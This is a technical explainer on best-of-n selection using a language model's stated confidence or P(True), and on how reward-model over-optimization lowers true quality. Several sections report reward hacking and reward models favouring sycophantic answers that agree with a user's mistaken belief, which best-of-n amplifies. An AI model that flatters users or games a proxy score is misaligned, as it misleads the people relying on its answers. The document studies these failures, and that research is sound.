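# Stated confidence and P(True) as ways to choose among a language model's answers after preference tuning

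## How a model can score its own answers, and what choosing among them requires

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over what might come next. The same model may therefore give several different answers if asked the same question eight times. Developers use extra computation to have a model attempt a question many times and then return one attempt, which improves accuracy without further training. Choosing that attempt is difficult because the correct answer isn't known outside a test. One method that takes little computation is to ask the model how likely each answer is to be right. It is less clear that this works in the chat models people use, because the training that makes them helpful also tends to make them overestimate how likely their answers are to be right.

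### One question, eight answers

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trivia question answered by Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Asked which UK city was the first to be European City of Culture, in 1990, the model answered York and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. The correct answer is Glasgow. Suppose the model attempted the question eight times and answered York four times, Glasgow three times and Liverpool once. Each of the eight answers is a candidate, and a program has to choose one to return.

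The simplest program takes a majority vote, also called self-consistency, and returns the most frequent answer, here York. This does well when the right answer is also the most common one, though it can need many samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that when a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. Majority vote also works poorly for essays and other open-ended work, where no two samples match.

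Best-of-n samples n candidates, scores each and returns the one with the highest score, instead of counting how often each answer appears. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, then at least one of n attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.3 and n = 10, where the chance is 97%. Best-of-n reaches that accuracy only if the scorer never errs. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every question, but in real question sets it varies. On one set of trivia questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B got 74.7% right with a single attempt, and Xi and colleagues raised this to 78.6% with a majority vote over sixteen. A perfect chooser would have reached 87.2%, because on some questions all sixteen attempts were wrong. With p at 0.747, the formula gives almost 100%. A good score could therefore add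 at most 8.6 points to the accuracy of the majority vote.

The usual scorer is a reward model, a separate model that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, and then gives any answer a single number. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes reward models as common in state-of-the-art methods but expensive to run. They also learn what people prefer, which is only a stand-in for what is correct. If people preferred a fluent but wrong answer, "York", to a hesitant but correct one, "Glasgow", the reward model will tend to repeat their mistake.

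### Two scores that need no second model

A self-score is a score that a model gives its own candidate answers. The more familiar kind is stated confidence, where the model writes how sure it is, as a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". The prompt can be very short.

> Question: Which UK city was the first European City of Culture? Proposed answer: York. From 0 to 100, how likely is this answer to be correct? Reply with the number only.

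The program reads the written number, say 85, as 0.85. There are many variants. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had the model either give its answer and probability together or give the probability in a second round. They also tried phrases instead of numbers, which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Taubenfeld and colleagues always asked for the score afterwards, so that the request could not change the answer. Asking afterwards adds about twenty tokens of prompt and one token of output to an answer that usually runs to hundreds.

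P(True) starts from a yes-or-no question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it in experiments on models of the AI company Anthropic, with a prompt much like this one:

> Question: Which UK city was the first European City of Culture? Proposed answer: York. Is this answer (A) True or (B) False? The answer is:

Here the score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token (in this layout, to the letter A). If York gets 0.93 and Glasgow gets 0.88, best-of-n returns York. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for a 1 or a 0 instead and read the probability of the 1, because "True" and "False" are also the answers to some test questions, which seemed to confuse the models.

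P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so two candidate answers rarely tie, though the gap between them may be tiny. Written confidence scores are coarser. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade other models' answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about twenty different values. Two similar answers to the same prompt got identical grades in about two thirds of comparisons. A model that writes down its own confidence could easily reuse a few values in the same way. However, P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Tian and colleagues got around this by asking the same true-or-false question several times and counting how often the model replied "True", which makes the score coarse again.

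Other scores are computed from the likelihood of the answer's own text, such as Kang and colleagues' self-certainty and the token-level measures that *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares. They differ from stated confidence and P(True) because computing them doesn't involve asking the model whether its answer is correct.

### What preference tuning does to a model

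A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues whatever text it receives, and it needs further training to answer questions like a chat assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that contractors wrote to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the training set). Next, people rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This last stage uses no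 new human labels. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Preference tuning includes both methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pretraining. Preference tuning comes after supervised fine-tuning, and many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In Lambert's account, preference tuning mostly shapes style and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in ability.

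Neither PPO nor DPO, as normally used, rewards the model for accurate probabilities. Tian and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning objective moves probability towards the most preferred answers, whereas a well-calibrated model would spread it according to how often each answer is right. Rewarding checkable correctness doesn't obviously fix this because, as Xi and colleagues point out, a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns the same as a wrong answer. So there is good reason to expect inaccurate self-scores from tuned models. How much this harms the choice among eight answers depends on the kind of inaccuracy, and the usual measurements give different results.

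### Calibration, and ranking within one question

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed accuracy. Of all the answers with a score near 0.8, about 80% should be right. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into ten bins by score. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

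ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average score in bin − accuracy in bin|

A perfectly calibrated score has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If a model gives ten answers a score of 0.9 each and six of them are right, the ECE is 0.30, and the model is overconfident because its scores are higher than its accuracy. Xi and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

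Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on two-option questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. The Brier score partly corrects this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The system that always reports 50% gets 0.25, while the ten answers at 0.9 with six right do worse, at 0.33. The Brier score gets close to zero only when the model's scores are high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

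To measure ranking alone, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC.

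Pooled AUROC mixes the answers to all questions, so it may compare a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. Within-question discrimination compares a correct and a wrong candidate for the same question. It leaves out questions on which every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong, since there is nothing to choose between. The formula printed in Taubenfeld and colleagues gives a tie no credit, while the one in Zhou and colleagues gives it half. Half credit seems to fit best-of-n better, because a random pick between a correct and a wrong candidate with equal scores is right half the time.

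An example from Taubenfeld and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the Brier score is 0.0475, which is excellent, and the pooled AUROC is 0.95, because most correct answers belong to easy questions and most wrong ones to hard questions. Yet all eight candidates for any one question have the same score, so within-question discrimination is exactly 0.5 and best-of-8 is a random draw. It gets 50% of the questions right, the same as a single attempt. A perfect chooser would get about 67%, since a hard question has about a one-in-three chance of at least one correct answer among eight.

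Such a score would still be useful for deciding which questions to pass to a human expert. It just can't pick an answer.

Real scores show the same pattern, but less extremely. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, and had Qwen3-14B state its confidence in each answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.825, but within-question discrimination was only 0.639 on the 266 questions that had both correct and wrong answers. A smaller Mistral model scored 0.669 pooled and 0.585 within questions. Across four question sets, counting how often each answer came up ranked the candidates better than stated confidence did for both models. Both models are fairly small and the questions were short and factual, so the gap may well differ for other models or kinds of question.

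Landesberg found the same pattern in scores from a separate judge, so the problem isn't limited to self-scores. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which fell to 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Using these grades to choose the best of four answers captured only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. Most of the variation in both the grades and the reference scores was between prompts, and agreement there doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The many ties made the choices worse. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top grade, the program picks at random, and the expected quality drops from 0.90 to about 0.74.

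### Two kinds of error

Best-of-n needs the right order among candidates for one question. Overconfidence that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change that order, so it might be fairly harmless here, even though it gets most of the attention in research on tuned models. Taubenfeld and colleagues let nine tuned models weight votes by their own confidence and found that the best-calibrated score was the least useful one. But overconfidence usually comes with other changes that can affect the order. Scores that training has pushed up towards 1 have little room left to differ, which produces ties or near-ties. Training may also raise the scores of right and wrong answers by different amounts.

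Reward models can fail differently. Their scores may be well spread out and still favor the wrong candidate, and a larger n makes such errors more likely to decide the choice. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) treats best-of-n against a reward model as standard practice and cites measurements of this over-optimization, in which selecting too hard on an imperfect score lowers true quality. A self-score that was merely compressed would do less harm, since it would make the choice among the model's own answers random. A self-score that favors wrong answers could be as harmful as a bad reward model, or worse if the answering model and the scoring model make the same errors. Does the overconfidence of preference-tuned models harm the choice among their answers, and if so, does it do as much harm as a reward model's errors?

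## What happens when answers are selected hard against a reward model

A reward model's errors do more harm when there are more candidates to choose from. With two or three, a score that usually favors the better answer will usually help. With thousands, at least one candidate probably has a high score only because the reward model scored it too high by mistake, and best-of-n returns that one. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse, since the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item. In language models it leads to over-optimization, which researchers can measure only by comparing the imperfect score with a true one.

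### A reward model that stands in for people

Paying people to judge enough answers to trace a whole curve would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote n answers to each prompt, and best-of-n returned the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues recorded the gold score of the chosen answer but did not use gold scores to choose it.

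Their appendix follows one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters. Some of the picks were:

| n | Answer that the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

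The proxy score never falls as n grows, because adding answers to a pool cannot lower its maximum. The gold score can rise or fall. Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-100 selected the tornado answer instead. Averaged over many prompts, these jumps smooth out, and the gold score rises at first and later falls.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n, and the curve

The number of candidates is an awkward measure of how hard one is selecting, since going from one candidate to eight matters far more than going from 1,000 to 1,007. Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-n returns with the answers that the model writes unaided. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

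KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence formula comes from replacing each answer's score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1, among all the answers the model might write. The percentile of a single random answer is uniformly distributed, while that of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 for n = 8, 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

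The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. The difference matters for short factual answers. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are "York" and the scorer ranks that answer highest. At most, best-of-n will return "York" every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n gets.

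Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward from best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α term is the early gain and the β term is the damage, which takes over as d grows. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero, no better than a single random answer, at d = α/β. Since KL is d squared, the whole gain has gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. To take an invented case, if the peak came at a KL of 2 (n of about 19), nothing would remain at a KL of 8 (n of about 8,100). Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, so its fit there was a real prediction.

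Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers won, within the usual range of lengths, may score a rambling answer higher still. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall, because selecting on the gold score plus such noise would still raise gold reward, though by less than the proxy score suggests. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real at every n.

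Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Optimizing against the same proxies with PPO also produced a rise and then a fall, at larger KL divergences. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge their summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Runs that let the model move far often peaked after a quarter of the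 training data. A preference-tuned model may therefore already be somewhat over-optimized before anyone asks it to score its own answers.

### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with much larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, the largest possible n.

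In a simplified model with gold scores that follow a bell curve, the gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the log of the number of comparisons (log M) or the KL divergence (K). The two limits have different explanations.

The K limit applies even to a perfect scorer. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so the gain grows as the square root of K. The M limit arises because, in the simplified model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed that from choosing the best of 2M answers, and the limit is lower if only some of those answers are relevant to the prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

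For the 0.6-billion proxies, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. Steeply diminishing returns to extra data seem well supported, but the exact form seems somewhat less so.

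Aouad and colleagues plot full curves, up to n = 8,192, for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies at four training-set sizes. They fit the law to the highest point of each curve, whatever its n, so it puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict the n at which gold reward starts to fall. The ceiling in their theory also levels off instead of falling. They advise letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, which for best-of-n means that n can be of the same order as that number. If the simplified model is even roughly right, best-of-8 and best-of-16 are well below that limit for a reward model with a large and relevant training set.

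### Softer selection, and penalties for unfamiliar answers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for methods that are applied while a model is answering and don't change its training. The definition covers any such method with a parameter, such as n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence as it increases. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when true reward is lower beyond some setting, called the hacking threshold, than at that setting, even though the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. The analysis also allows for true reward that rises throughout, falls and later recovers, or falls from the start. If it falls from the start, the best policy is not to select at all.

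One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always returning the top one. With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If York scores 0.9, Glasgow 0.8 and Liverpool 0.5, then with λ = 10 the method returns York 72% of the time, Glasgow 27% and Liverpool 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses λ using a sample of answers with both true and proxy scores. It finds the λ at which a higher proxy score stops going with a higher true score among the selected answers. In a synthetic test, they took 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top slice of proxy scores. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n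 reached about 50. The trouble may appear around there because the chance that at least one candidate comes from the top 5% rises from 34% at n = 8 to 92% at n = 50. In a more realistic test, with trained proxies and a separate gold model, soft best-of-n reached the peak of the true-reward curve without the later fall.

Soft selection applies the same caution to every high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty from each candidate's reward that grows with how unfamiliar the candidate looks, a form of what reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the answering model. The network's error serves as the penalty because it is low for familiar kinds of answer and high for odd ones.

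The answering model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the true reward was whether the selected answer was correct. The test sets were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Yu and colleagues trained the penalty network only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
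|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Selecting among 512 candidates with the reward model alone gave almost no correct answers on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model. This may be partly because choosing the most ordinary-looking answer resembles a majority vote. Formatting may also have contributed. In one arithmetic problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer had also ignored the required format for the final number.

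### What reward models overvalue

Several features can make a poor answer rank higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, formatting such as lists and emojis, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, and found sycophancy in all five, along with a preference for confident wording. The test used only questions on which the reward model preferred the right answer when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases.

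Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for what best-of-n does with such a bias. Take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, and let u again be the answer's percentile under the score. Then

change in how often the trait appears = n × Cov(trait, u^(n−1))

where Cov is the covariance over the model's own answers. As n grows, u^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the very highest percentiles, so what counts is which answers crowd the top of the ranking. The expression doesn't depend on where the score comes from. Provided that ties are rare, it holds equally for a self-score, with "wrong" as the trait.

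Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, reward models scored answers that agreed with the mistake higher on average than answers that corrected it. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can introduce another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize long answers, even correct ones, after their developers tried to remove the preference for length. Removing the length signal from the reward models' internal features raised average accuracy on GSM8K with 64 candidates only from 62.1% to 62.8%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length is most likely to shift the pressure onto sycophancy and expressed confidence.

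### Preference is a different yardstick from correctness

The gold-model experiments measure preference quality, while most studies of self-scores check whether the answer is right. In the riddle above, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48, so by the experiment's standard best-of-30,000 improved on the correct answer. How well best-of-n does can also depend on the measure of preference. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is suboptimal when judged by expected reward but optimal up to constant factors when judged by win rate, the chance of beating a comparison answer.

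Accuracy also limits the possible gain and harm in a way that a preference score doesn't. A gold score can keep rising with n, but accuracy can't exceed what a perfect chooser would reach, and no scorer can do harm on a question where every candidate is right. The curves of Gao and colleagues therefore can't show how many correct answers a bad score would lose at a given n. The experiments of Yu and colleagues give better evidence because they count correct answers. On GSM8K, accuracy fell at large n with every reward model they tried, though these were small models and the reported losses are for 512 candidates, far more than the ten or sixteen that Xi and colleagues sampled per question.

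## Inflated, compressed and biased scores: a worked comparison

Choosing among ten or twenty of a model's answers by its own faulty scores may lose correct answers, depending on what is wrong with the scores. They may be too high for every candidate (inflation), too close together (compression), or higher for wrong candidates than for right ones (bias). A few invented numbers are enough to work out how each fault affects the choice.

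### Inflation

Suppose a model scores four answers to the City of Culture question, and training then replaces each score with its fourth root, which is higher for any score between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Original score | Inflated score | Inflated, to the nearest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| York | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Liverpool | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Edinburgh | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

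The original scores add up to 1, as they should when only one city can be right. The inflated scores add up to about 2.7, so they are grossly overconfident. But Glasgow has the highest score in both columns, so best-of-4 returns the same answer.

Best-of-n picks the same answer after any strictly increasing change to the scores, meaning one that keeps higher scores higher. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) notes that best-of-n depends on scores only through their ranks. The change can differ from one question to the next, since best-of-n never compares candidates across questions.

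So repairing this kind of overconfidence doesn't help selection either. Landesberg fitted a calibration curve that never falls to the grades of five judge models. The grades' correlation with reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible best-of-4 gain that the judges captured fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

The argument holds only if the change to the scores is strictly increasing, and rounding isn't. If the model writes its confidence in tenths, the original scores still put Glasgow first (0.5 against 0.3), but the inflated ones tie Glasgow with York, and the program picks between them at random. P(True) would still distinguish 0.82 from 0.76. The argument also covers only methods that take the highest score. Soft best-of-n with λ = 10 returns Glasgow 74% of the time with the original scores and 59% with the inflated ones, and a vote weighted by confidence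 would shift too.

### Compression and bias with two score levels

In the most severe case of compression, the model gives only two scores, say 0.9 and 0.8. Each candidate is correct with probability p. A correct candidate gets the high score with probability a, and a wrong one with probability b. Best-of-n picks at random among the candidates tied for the highest score.

The chance that a candidate is correct and has the high score is pa, and the chance that it is wrong and has the high score is (1 − p)b. Add these to get t, the chance that any one candidate has the high score:

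t = pa + (1 − p)b

With probability 1 − (1 − t)^n, at least one of the n candidates has the high score. The program returns one of those, and it is correct with probability pa/t. Otherwise all n have the low score, and a random pick from them is correct with probability p(1 − a)/(1 − t). So

accuracy = [1 − (1 − t)^n] × pa/t + (1 − t)^n × p(1 − a)/(1 − t)

*T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that check solutions with tools such as computer code, derives this formula for p = 0.5. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a version for any number of score levels. The table shows accuracy in percent for three invented scores, all with p = 0.5.

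| Score | a | b | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | Very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.60 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Compressed | 0.95 | 0.85 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Biased | 0.50 | 0.80 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

A perfect chooser would reach 99.6% with eight candidates, so even the informative score falls well short. The compressed score gains almost nothing from the extra computation but never does worse than a single attempt. The biased score is the only one whose accuracy falls as n grows. This resembles over-optimization, although the measured reward-model curves rose before they fell, while this one falls from the start.

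The last column is the precision of the high score, the share of high-scoring candidates that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) subtracts the accuracy of a single attempt from this precision and calls the difference "verifier gain". The gain is 25 points for the informative score, 2.8 for the compressed one and −11.5 for the biased one. At large n, multiplying the odds that a single attempt is right by a/b gives the odds that the returned answer is right, which leads to the same numbers. The informative score has a/b = 3, so even odds become three to one, while the compressed score has a/b = 1.12, so they become only 1.12 to one.

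Within-question discrimination, with half credit for ties, is 0.5 + (a − b)/2 for a two-level score. That is 0.70 for the informative score, 0.55 for the compressed one and 0.35 for the biased one. For best-of-2 it settles the matter, because accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p) times the discrimination. For larger n it doesn't. Consider two other scores that also have a discrimination of 0.70:

- With a = 0.4 and b = 0, accuracy is 89.5% at n = 8 and approaches 100%.
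- With a = 0.95 and b = 0.55, accuracy never gets above 63.3%.

A score that reserves its top level for a few answers is therefore more useful than one that gives it to almost every answer, even when the two discriminate equally well. This is probably the most direct way overconfidence hurts best-of-n. If tuning makes a model call most of its answers near-certain, b rises towards 1, and a can't stay much larger than b because it can't exceed 1.

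### Getting more levels out of a compressed score

A model that gives compressed scores may still be able to tell the candidates apart. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, two or more answers tied for the highest grade 99% of the time. When the judge, GPT-5, compared two answers directly instead of grading each one, ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain that its choices captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were very easy, though. In a stricter best-of-4 test that counted the tokens spent, comparing every pair did worse than grading.

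Another remedy is to repeat the true-or-false question, as Tian and colleagues did, but its effect on accuracy depends on how the program combines the replies. With the compressed score and three independent replies, if a majority of "True" replies counts as the high score, a correct candidate gets it 99.3% of the time and a wrong one 93.9%. This brings the two rates proportionally closer, so large-n accuracy drops from 52.8% to 51.4%. If the program instead counts the "True" replies, correct candidates get the top score, three out of three, 85.7% of the time and wrong ones 61.4%, which raises large-n accuracy to 58.3%.

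With the informative score, even the majority vote helps, raising the limit from 75% to 86%. Iyengar proves that, in general, a majority vote over repeated checks lowers the limit when it multiplies the wrong acceptances by a larger factor than the right ones. Real LLM judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their verdicts were also far from independent. About a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so asking again often repeats the mistake.

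### Mixed questions

A real set of questions will mix these cases. Suppose the informative score describes 80% of questions and the biased score the other 20%. Average accuracy then rises with every extra candidate, from 50% at n = 1 to 67.1% at n = 8 and 67.7% at very large n, while accuracy on the biased questions falls from 50% to 38.5%. A developer who looks only at the average would miss this drop. Such a biased group is plausible, since researchers have found questions on which models score their own wrong answers above their right ones.

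A rarer bias can produce the rise and fall seen with reward models. Suppose scores on 80% of questions stay the same, but on the other 20%, correct candidates get the high score only 2% of the time and wrong ones 10%. With few candidates, none gets the high score on most of these questions, so the bias has little effect. With many, a wrong answer is almost always chosen.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Very large |
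|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 57.6 | 64.6 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

On the affected questions, within-question discrimination is 0.46, slightly below chance (0.5), yet best-of-n accuracy falls to 17% as n grows. This can happen because discrimination averages over all pairs of candidates, while best-of-n accuracy at large n depends only on the highest-scored candidates.

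With a two-level score, accuracy on a single question can only move in one direction. Average accuracy rises and then falls because accuracy rises quickly on most questions and falls slowly on the rest. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found something similar for majority votes among GPT-3.5's answers. More votes helped on questions where the right answer was the most common one and hurt where a wrong answer was, so accuracy on a mixture of the two kinds could rise and then fall.

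### Normally distributed errors

P(True) varies continuously, and so does the quality of essays and other open-ended work. In a simple model of this case, quality is normally distributed and the score equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among the candidates for one question.

When score and quality are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, quality equals ρ times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score doesn't favor high or low remainders, so the remainder adds nothing on average, and the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected highest score. The highest of n scores is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of n qualities, so best-of-n gets exactly the fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect chooser would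 get. For example, the best of eight draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing among eight answers by a score with ρ = 0.5 raises expected quality by about 0.71 standard deviations. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the underlying result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

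If the error varies as much as quality does, ρ is 0.71, so selection gets 71% of the best possible gain. Independent error can shrink ρ towards zero but not below it, so the gain never becomes a loss, whatever n is. By this rule, GPT-5's grades should have captured 27% of the possible gain, but they captured 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties.

When the outcome is simply right or wrong, the shape of the error matters more. Suppose that half of the candidates are right, with true quality 1, and the rest have true quality 0. A wrong candidate needs one more point of lucky error than a right one to reach the same score. Gui and colleagues work out what happens at very high scores:

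- With bell-curve errors, each further point of luck is harder to come by than the last. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, right candidates are 1.6 times as common as wrong ones at a score of 1 and 33 times as common at a score of 4. Accuracy keeps climbing towards 100%.
- With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, each further point of luck is equally hard to come by. If it makes an error 2.7 times rarer, right candidates are never more than 2.7 times as common as wrong ones, and accuracy levels off at 73%.
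- With still heavier tails, huge errors are common enough that one more point makes almost no difference. A very high score then carries no information, and accuracy drifts back to the 50% of a random pick.

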